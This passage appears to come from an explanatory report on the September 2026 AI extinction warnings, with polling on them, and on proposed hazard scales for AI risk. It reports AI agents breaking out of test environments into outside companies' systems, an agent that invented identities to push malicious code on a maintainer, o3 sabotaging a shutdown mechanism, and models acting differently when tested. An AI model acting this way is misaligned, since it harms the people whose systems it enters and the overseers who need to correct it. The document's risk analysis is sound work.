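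At the Senate hearing, Kokotajlo predicted an "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that companies will have automated AI research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, another forecaster recently doubled their estimate of the chance of full automation by the same date, to a little under 30%. A single outcome can't prove either forecast wrong, so judging the forecasters will take many such predictions. The public will probably remember only the predictions that came with a story.

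## The extinction warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's warning contained no storyline and few details, but it drew far more attention than earlier warnings of the same kind. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

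### What Coxon and his former colleagues said

Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade was out. This, his best-known sentence, described other people's beliefs, and he did not claim to have discovered a new danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, Coxon wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act responsibly. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build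 such systems.

Within a day, several colleagues had confirmed the claim about their own beliefs. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

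Hubinger also said that the risk from existing models was "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. Zeteo reports that Coxon made the same distinction on CNN the next evening. This qualification spread less widely than the 10% figure.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years", and that senior employees tended to be the most concerned. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Support also came from outside the company. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", and that Paul Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's board, now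 saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano's statement is perhaps more informative than Hinton's, because he had long expected AI to advance gradually enough for people to make it safe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) took this to mean that the two men had never disagreed about the facts, only about whether to keep building.

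### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. X counts the same person more than once, so the number of readers is lower, but similar posts had far fewer views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for a post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million after two days.

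Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says the reason is that fear attracts attention. Fear alone can't explain the difference, because Sharma's message was frightening too. Lambert also compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had since dried out. In the seven months between the two resignations, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed escapes of their own. Most Americans had also turned against new data centres, according to polls that Lichtenberg cites, so many people already had a grievance against the industry.

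Coxon himself credited the timing. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he had also given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. Lambert suspects that he asked campaign groups to share the post, but thinks he acted in good faith and that nobody expected the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. One viral post is too little evidence to separate the effects of these causes from one another or from luck.

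Lichtenberg also mentions a kind of luck that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence of whether he was right.

### Congress and the White House

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action within three days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes their ideas as being at an early stage. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence because, he said, "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted an existing bill to make developers build in a "kill switch". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican,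 wanted a special session of Congress. Nathaniel Moran, also a Republican, asked for prudent rules because "we need AI to flourish".

House leaders showed no such urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and the Speaker planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won.

One senior Democrat on a House committee thought Coxon was wrong. The member, whose party was mostly responding to the warning, told Solender anonymously that people who came with "extreme predictions like that" usually damaged their own credibility. But the member still wanted somebody to look into the subject, and supported a special committee on AI partly because it could "do that work for me".

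Asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, President Trump replied, "No, I don't have any," as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. He was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind the United States. His government also favoured light regulation, and had won the G20 countries' support for it a week earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

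The White House nevertheless took two steps within a month. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*.

These measures came after Coxon's resignation, but any of three other developments could have led to them without him. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere had alarmed officials before he posted, more than a thousand AI company employees had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow development, and an election was approaching.

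### What Americans told pollsters

Several organisations polled Americans that month. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, which was the most quoted figure. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports similar results from a *Politico* poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. For comparison, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a 2024 survey, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes one taken three months before Coxon resigned.

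| Poll | Date | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarketingProfs | 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| *Politico*, in Landymore | September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds at least "moderate"; 17% "almost certain" |
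| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned; 35% somewhat |

The 36% and 73% figures in the table come from different questions, so they don't show that concern doubled. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with than the statement that AI will end the human race. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since someone who puts the risk at 1% might be very concerned because of what is at stake, while someone who puts it at 30% might have decided not to worry. Jain's question about what was likely comes closest to asking for a probability, and it produced the lowest figure.

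One Quinnipiac question does allow a comparison over time. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share the pollsters say had changed little since March. The warnings may have made people more worried about extinction without changing how they expected AI to affect their own lives.

Support for stopping AI development depended on which options pollsters offered. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS also found that people wanted development slowed rather than halted.

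### Belief without priority

Jain's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely and did not name it, so among those who thought it likely, the share who ranked other issues higher was about

25 / 27 ≈ 93%.

This looks absurd if "likely" means what it usually does, but it may not mean that in a survey. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 what might wipe out humanity, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, and many people may have meant only that they could imagine it happening.

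There are also more sensible explanations. Jain's question, as reported, specified no timeframe, so a voter may expect extinction in two centuries but a rent increase next month. Voters may also think nothing can be done about extinction, or see no candidate offering to act. Respondents could name only two issues, and AI could have come third for many of them. The poll was taken before September, so AI may have risen in voters' priorities since.

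Most of the September questions did not test priorities. Quinnipiac came closest when it asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which 86% supported. But respondents would probably expect the slowdown to burden the companies. To find out how much the belief matters, pollsters would have to ask what people would give up for it, or researchers would have to track whether people wrote to a representative, gave money or changed their vote.

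In the 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is surprising because experience with a harmless chatbot might reassure people. Heavy users may simply read more about AI, but familiarity with the tools had not made most of them dismiss the danger.

### Who gains from the warning

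Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or a calculated use of fear to advertise the company.

Republican senators suspected a different benefit. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz accused giant companies of "rent-seeking", or using government to protect profits, and thought they wanted rules that would "lock us into market dominance". Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses asking for regulation had wanted to keep out competitors. Ted Budd wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own future security products. But Greg Landsman, a House Democrat, told Solender that Congress had no excuse for delay, since even the industry wanted to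 be regulated.

Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" two weeks earlier. He may not have changed his mind, because a danger can be real even if a company tries to profit from the rules against it. Doubts about a speaker's motives are a reason to give their word less weight and to read the proposed law carefully, but they aren't evidence that the risk is small.

Coxon had a good answer to the suspicion that he was trying to raise Anthropic's valuation. He left the company after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he would be unlikely to accuse that company of gambling with people's lives if he wanted to raise their price. He did gain fame, and he told *Wired* that he might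 go into independent commentary on AI.

His former colleagues could not give that answer, because they still worked for the company. Coxon offered one on their behalf, writing that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and "express fear privately". If so, they are doing the reverse of what an advertiser would do. But outsiders have to take his word for the private conversations.

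The public seems to have found the marketing theory less convincing than the senators did. Only 26% of respondents in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders were issuing the warnings as a stunt, even though 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can distrust a company and still believe it when it says its product is dangerous. Distrust may even make the warning more believable, since people who think executives are reckless have one more reason to fear what they are building.

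### An accusation without documents

Journalists who took the danger seriously still wanted proof of misconduct. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had shared no emails or screenshots, named no project that regulators could stop and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to lead to bad policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing that the companies were hiding.

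Coxon agreed that he had no secrets to reveal, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners". His statement that neither company was "acting responsibly" was therefore weaker than it sounded, at least for Anthropic. He was objecting to the race itself, which was already public knowledge.

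Marks offered more evidence. He pointed out that models from several developers had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments and into real-world companies", although nobody had asked them to. He also said that researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. The hacking incidents are public, and outsiders have investigated some of them. They show that the companies sometimes fail to control their systems, but extinction would require several further steps.

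Lambert disputes those steps in Interconnects, arguing that self-improving AI would still be slowed by human organisations and by weaknesses that more computing power does not fix. He concludes that nobody has shown that it leads to the catastrophe the researchers describe. A reader replied that the Hugging Face attack had already involved a serious loss of control, without any self-improvement. The two were partly talking about different dangers. Lambert thinks attacks on critical infrastructure are well worth worrying about, but considers complete extinction too improbable to discuss.

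Forlini saw one advantage in Coxon's vagueness, which was that other employees might find it easier to speak up if they did not have to prove a case first. That may be right, but the public would then hear more warnings and still have no way to judge them.

### Staying at the company

Hubinger thought there was more than a one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and he kept working at a company that was building it. Scott said that people with families should not be building something that would kill them. This objection appeals to common sense because we usually judge what people believe by what they do.

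The usual defence is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is better if careful people do it. Marks cited commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Suppose that a safety researcher thinks the risk is 10.0% if they stay and 10.1% if they leave. Staying is then the right choice, however frightening the 10% is. In a world of 8 billion people, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is worth

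0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected lives.

The defence is coherent, but someone who mainly wanted to keep a well-paid job could use it too, and listeners cannot check the 0.1 figure. Every company in the race could also use it at the same time, which is why Coxon rejected it. He urged researchers not to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

Amodei's position raised the same doubt on a larger scale. That week he published an essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together. Landymore says Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. paddo described Amodei's plan as one to keep building. Both can be true, since a company may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. To a listener, though, such a company looks much like one that doesn't intend to slow down.

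### A bare 10%

Hubinger gave his estimate without a range, a method or, as GDN Online noted, an account of how the deaths would happen. Lambert thinks such estimates are useless but credited Hubinger with saying clearly that he meant killing all humans. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that others who talk of "doom" may mean the collapse of civilisation, and says there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

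Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for being very unsure about something unprecedented. Axios suggested that people outside heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains the alarm well, but Boeing's figure would presumably rest on tests and crash records, while Hubinger's was a personal opinion. His estimate was in line with surveys of AI researchers, which also record opinions and have produced medians of 5% to 10% for similar outcomes.

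The number also changed as people repeated it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which means 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* introduced both men's statements as a warning about "this decade", and paddo attached Hubinger's 10% to the same period. Even if a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the share falling in the 4.3 years to the end of 2030 would be only

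1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4%.

Hubinger thought the present risk was low and expected the danger to come from later systems, so on his view the early years should account for less than an even share of the total risk. A reader who remembered "10% by 2030" had therefore unknowingly more than doubled the risk that Hubinger's view implied for that period.

### Party identity

Some listeners had already formed an opinion of the people giving the warnings. Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He meant a network of billionaires attached to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Coxon told *Time* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the heads of the AI companies had said the same things in public. This is a fair reply to the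 charge that only a fringe believes in the danger, but it is less useful with people who also distrust the heads of the companies.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* suggests that the subject is becoming partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives did. The September warnings can't have started this, because YouGov had already found a party gap in March, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

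Other results show a smaller divide. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. They differed more over a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, found no significant link between politics and overall concern about AI. However, its measure of concern combined 16 different worries, and extinction may divide people more than most of them.

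Lambert expects the episode to harden opinion on both sides. He thinks people who want AI to advance faster will dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers", and that it will become harder to take the risks seriously without believing in extinction. Lambert has a stake in this because he supports open models, which anyone can download and which a frightened government might restrict. So far the polls only partly support his prediction. Conservatives were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023, so three years of warnings had neither put them off nor persuaded more of them.

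## Proposals for an AI hazard scale

When Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, readers could not compare his estimate with an official rating, as they could for an asteroid. Several people and organisations have proposed such a rating for AI, and AI companies already use graded thresholds. These scales measure different things, including the chance of a catastrophe, the abilities of a single model and the damage from past incidents.

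### Scales modelled on Torino

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, published in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Alexey Turchin and the engineer David Denkenberger proposed a six-colour scale for threats to civilisation, from white to purple. A threat's colour depends on the probability of catastrophe over the next 100 years or, when that is unknown, as with AI, on experts' judgement of how much prevention the danger calls for. Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red, nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

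They argue that this avoids claims about probabilities nobody can measure, because the prevention a danger requires is often "not very sensitive to the probability". But experts can hardly say how much prevention a danger requires without some idea of how probable it is, so the colour still depends on their opinion of the probability, and readers can no longer see that opinion.

In 2023 the physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a "Torino scale for AI" on the blog site Science 2.0. He listed seven threats, from stock market disruption to a superintelligence with its own goals, rated the likelihood and severity of each, and combined the two ratings into an index from 0 to 10. Threats with limited effects score 0 to 4, and major social disruptions score 4 to 8. A threat to humanity's existence scores 10 if its probability is above 0.01%, and 9 if it is lower.

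Under this rule, a 0.4% chance of extinction and a 10% chance both score 10, and a one-in-a-billion chance scores 9. The index ranks extinction as worse than a market crash, but it can't show whether extinction is becoming more or less likely. Dorigo called his ratings "totally arbitrary" and warned against using them to allocate resources. He hoped that people who disagreed with his numbers would argue in a more orderly way.

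### Clocks

The best-known symbolic warning is the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which shows how close its board thinks humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 the board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) lists unregulated AI among the reasons.

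The Swiss business school IMD runs a clock for AI alone, the *AI Safety Clock*. IMD describes its subject as "uncontrolled" artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that act without human oversight and could do significant harm. Staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and consider how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts, how far it can affect the physical world and how well governments regulate it. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024, and stood at 20 minutes a year later (IMD, 2025) and 18 in March 2026 (IMD, 2026).

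It isn't clear what a minute means. The clock moved 11 minutes in 18 months, and at that pace it would reach midnight in another

18 / 11 × 18 ≈ 29 months,

or about August 2028. IMD makes no such forecast and says that it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AI. Nor can anyone compare the two clocks, since 85 seconds on one and 18 minutes on the other do not mean that AI is the smaller part of the danger. Clocks attract attention and show which way their keepers think things are going, but nobody can work out from published rules what the time should be.

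### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first policy setting such thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds for OpenAI's models. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that severe harm means thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the framework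 gives no probabilities for particular risks. The thresholds therefore classify models by capability and don't measure how likely harm is.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still preparing, had Critical cybersecurity abilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This is a cautious way to apply a threshold, because the company does not wait for proof of danger. But it leaves unclear whether Astra had the abilities or only did too well for OpenAI's tests to rule them out.

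Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic's first policy tied each level of ability to required safeguards. The main sections of the version in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. Its notes on the AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. GovAI, a research centre, thinks on balance that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments "that won't be followed in practice". That may be right for a company policy, but a public scale needs more stability. When astronomers reworded the Torino scale, they kept the same calculations so people could still compare old ratings with new ones.

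### Risk tiers and engineering methods

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports the results of a meeting of specialists at Oxford who wanted all companies to use the same risk levels. They would sort AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Developers would rate a system before and during training and again after release, because new tools can make an old model more dangerous.

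Caputo and colleagues think numbers work best for cyberattacks. Attacks are common enough to provide a baseline, victims often report them, and AI will probably defeat weakly protected systems before well-protected ones, so small harms should warn of larger ones. The possible outcomes of loss of control vary so much that its severity is hard to estimate. Where numbers don't work, they would describe representative scenarios and treat partial signs of one as a lower tier. If even that is impossible, they would use what the model can do instead.

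Engineers estimate the danger from a nuclear power station by tracing the sequences of failures that could damage its core and combining their probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a similar method for AI. Assessors trace the paths from a system's abilities to harm in society, place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

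AI models have no equivalent of a power grid's generators and transformers, whose failure rates are known, and they can fail in ways that no assessor has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing them to modelling a control system that could "spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Their method still requires assessors to show which step they are guessing at, which helps critics more than a bare estimate of 10% does.

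### Rating what has already happened

A scale that rates past events doesn't require forecasting. The international scale for nuclear accidents runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. It also covers safety system failures that hurt nobody, which can reach level 3.

The closest equivalent for AI is MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grew out of a tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). A language model reads the reports in a public database of AI incidents and rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT says the model's ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But people submit the reports voluntarily, so a rise in recorded serious incidents may only mean that more people are reporting them. The tracker also misses harms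 that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

Unlike the nuclear scale, MIT's scale rates an incident as negligible for any type of harm that was not reported, even if the incident was a near miss. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates incidents, in which harm occurs, from hazards, which could lead to harm. A scale for catastrophic risk most needs to cover hazards, because after a catastrophe it may be too late to learn.

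Event scales also need a higher top level than the British risk register has. The top level of the severity scale used by Saeri and colleagues covers both 1 million deaths and a threat to humanity's existence.

### A loss-of-control scale in use

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published the most developed proposal of 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). It borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. Its seven indicators of lost control are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal and gradual drift in behaviour. The table summarises the levels.

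| Level | Colour | What observers have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Green | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Yellow | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 | Orange | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Red | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
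| 5 | Black | Control has failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

The Institute for Security and Technology gave its first rating in August, when its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put that summer's incidents at level 2. They included the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Anthropic had also found that its models entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The think tank was most concerned by a test at Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to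 press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Under the scale's wording, these incidents could have rated higher. IST found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, which is enough for level 3. It found three in the case of the invented identities, and having three indicators is one of the signs listed at level 4. IST chose level 2 because the incidents had one indicator in common, unauthorised acquisition of resources. A low rating is defensible, since some safeguards were off and the British institute found no resulting harm. But two careful people could choose different levels from the same table, whereas astronomers working from the same orbit and energy would get the same Torino level.

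The level may not have risen over the summer either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in February that all seven indicators had already appeared in deployed systems, which seems to meet the test for level 2. The table also doesn't list actions for each level, so a minister who learns that AI has gone from yellow to orange wouldn't know what to do about it, the same problem American police chiefs had with terrorism alerts in 2003.

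### One threat, two estimates

A grid of likelihood against severity looks more exact, but using it requires a probability estimate. Suppose officials want to rate the risk of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. One adviser puts the chance at 0.4%, about the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament. Another puts it at 10%, a figure AI researchers also gave when asked some versions of the question, though those versions specified no date. The officials use this invented grid, which takes its tier names from Caputo and colleagues.

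| Deaths | Under 0.1% | 0.1–1% | Over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Acceptable | Acceptable | Risky |
| Millions | Acceptable | Risky | Dangerous |
| All or nearly all humans | Risky | Dangerous | Unacceptable |

An estimate of 0.4%, or 32 million expected deaths, makes the threat "dangerous", and an estimate of 10%, or 800 million expected deaths, makes it "unacceptable". If "dangerous" means that companies may continue with strict safeguards and "unacceptable" means that they must stop, the choice of adviser determines whether they may continue.

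The officials could end the disagreement by moving the last boundary from 1% to 0.1%, which would make both advisers rate the threat unacceptable, or to 20%, which would make both rate it dangerous. Neither change would add any information about AI, so whoever draws the grid has as much influence over the result as whoever makes the forecast.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In a July 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of it rest only on personal judgement. They also argued that a government should give people a better justification than personal judgement when it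 restricts what they may do.

Some people who give such estimates partly agree. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Forecasters can point to the superforecasters' record of accurate predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to very rare events, where mistakes are almost impossible to detect. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows why. On average, a forecaster who says f when the true probability is p loses (f − p)² points compared with a perfect forecaster. Someone who says 1% when the truth is 0.01% has exaggerated a hundredfold, but loses only

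(0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0001.

Saying 60% when the truth is 50% carries a penalty of 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent score and still be badly wrong about catastrophes, so the equal short-range scores of the tournament's two groups can't show which was right about extinction.

A government that refuses to put a number on a danger still has to judge how serious it is. If it does nothing, it is acting as if the danger were small or too expensive to reduce. Stating an estimate at least lets others criticise it. The blogger Scott Alexander defended such probabilities in 2024, partly because they are more informative than words such as "unlikely".

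Decision theorists have also studied how to act without a single agreed probability. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a rule for people who can name only a range: work out each option's expected result under every probability in the range, and choose the option whose worst result is best. Others look for policies that do reasonably well across the whole range. An invented example shows how far this helps. Suppose that compulsory safety tests would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. They would save

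0.1 × 32 million = 3.2 million expected lives at 0.4%

0.1 × 800 million = 80 million expected lives at 10%.

Unless the tests are extraordinarily costly, both advisers should support them. Now suppose a long halt to AI development would halve the risk but delay new medicines, causing 20 million deaths. The halt would save an expected 16 million lives on the lower estimate and 400 million on the higher one, so the first adviser should oppose it and the second should support it.

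Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that the right amount of prevention hardly depends on the probability therefore holds only for cheap measures. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for expensive measures, and officials can't avoid judging the risk in those cases.

### Rating the same threat by what people can observe

The two advisers might agree more easily on a rating that left out the probability. They could record what AI systems have done and how well safeguards have worked. For loss of control in the summer of 2026, the entry might read:

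- **Abilities:** agents have escaped from test environments, entered outside companies' systems and deceived a stranger without instructions to do so.
- **Safeguards:** some were switched off in these cases, and nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and a human reviewer stopped the malicious code.

Both advisers could sign this because it reports events that outsiders can check, and a critic who called it science fiction would have to dispute those events. Officials can also use it to see what needs fixing, starting with the monitoring, and it would change if the companies fixed those problems.

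A scale based on observations is an event scale, even if officials use it as a forecast. It does not show how far the observed events are from a catastrophe. In the same events, an adviser who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.4% will see agents that were trying too hard to finish a task, and one who puts it at 10% will see an early stage of something worse. The rating also leaves out abilities that nobody has seen yet. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit that by the time their scale reaches level 4, the systems responsible may already be widely used.

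*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts, with extinction as the most severe and permanent case. On this scale, an agent that staff can switch off within a week would rate far below one that nobody can remove. However, the paper's chart of 12 scenarios uses economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and duration, and economic impact is a poor measure of extinction.

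### How far the comparison with asteroids holds

The Torino scale works because astronomers can rely on several things that AI researchers mostly lack. Everyone who tracks an asteroid measures the same quantity, its position in the sky. Tests of AI models provide some shared measurements, but the results can depend on small details of the test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged it less often. Standard tests could reduce such differences, but they would still measure behaviour in a test, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

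AI also lacks a record like the craters from which astronomers estimate the background risk of impacts, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that nobody has yet introduced incident reporting widely. Compulsory reporting could establish a background rate for break-ins and frauds within a few years, much as aviation has one for accidents, but it could never establish one for extinction.

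Independent calculation is easier to arrange. Three centres worked out the orbit of 2024 YR4 from public data, whereas AI companies do much of the testing of their own models. The British institute's tests show that an outside body can test them too. OpenAI also invited METR to examine its agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, but only briefly and on specific questions. Independent testers would need regular access to unreleased models, and governments could require companies to provide it.

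Convergence is the hardest condition to meet. New observations eventually settle whether an asteroid will hit. More tests can settle what a particular AI model can do, but by then its developer has often released another. Debate has not brought risk estimates together either, as the 2022 tournament showed. A rating for AI as a whole would probably not stabilize, though a rating for a single model could.

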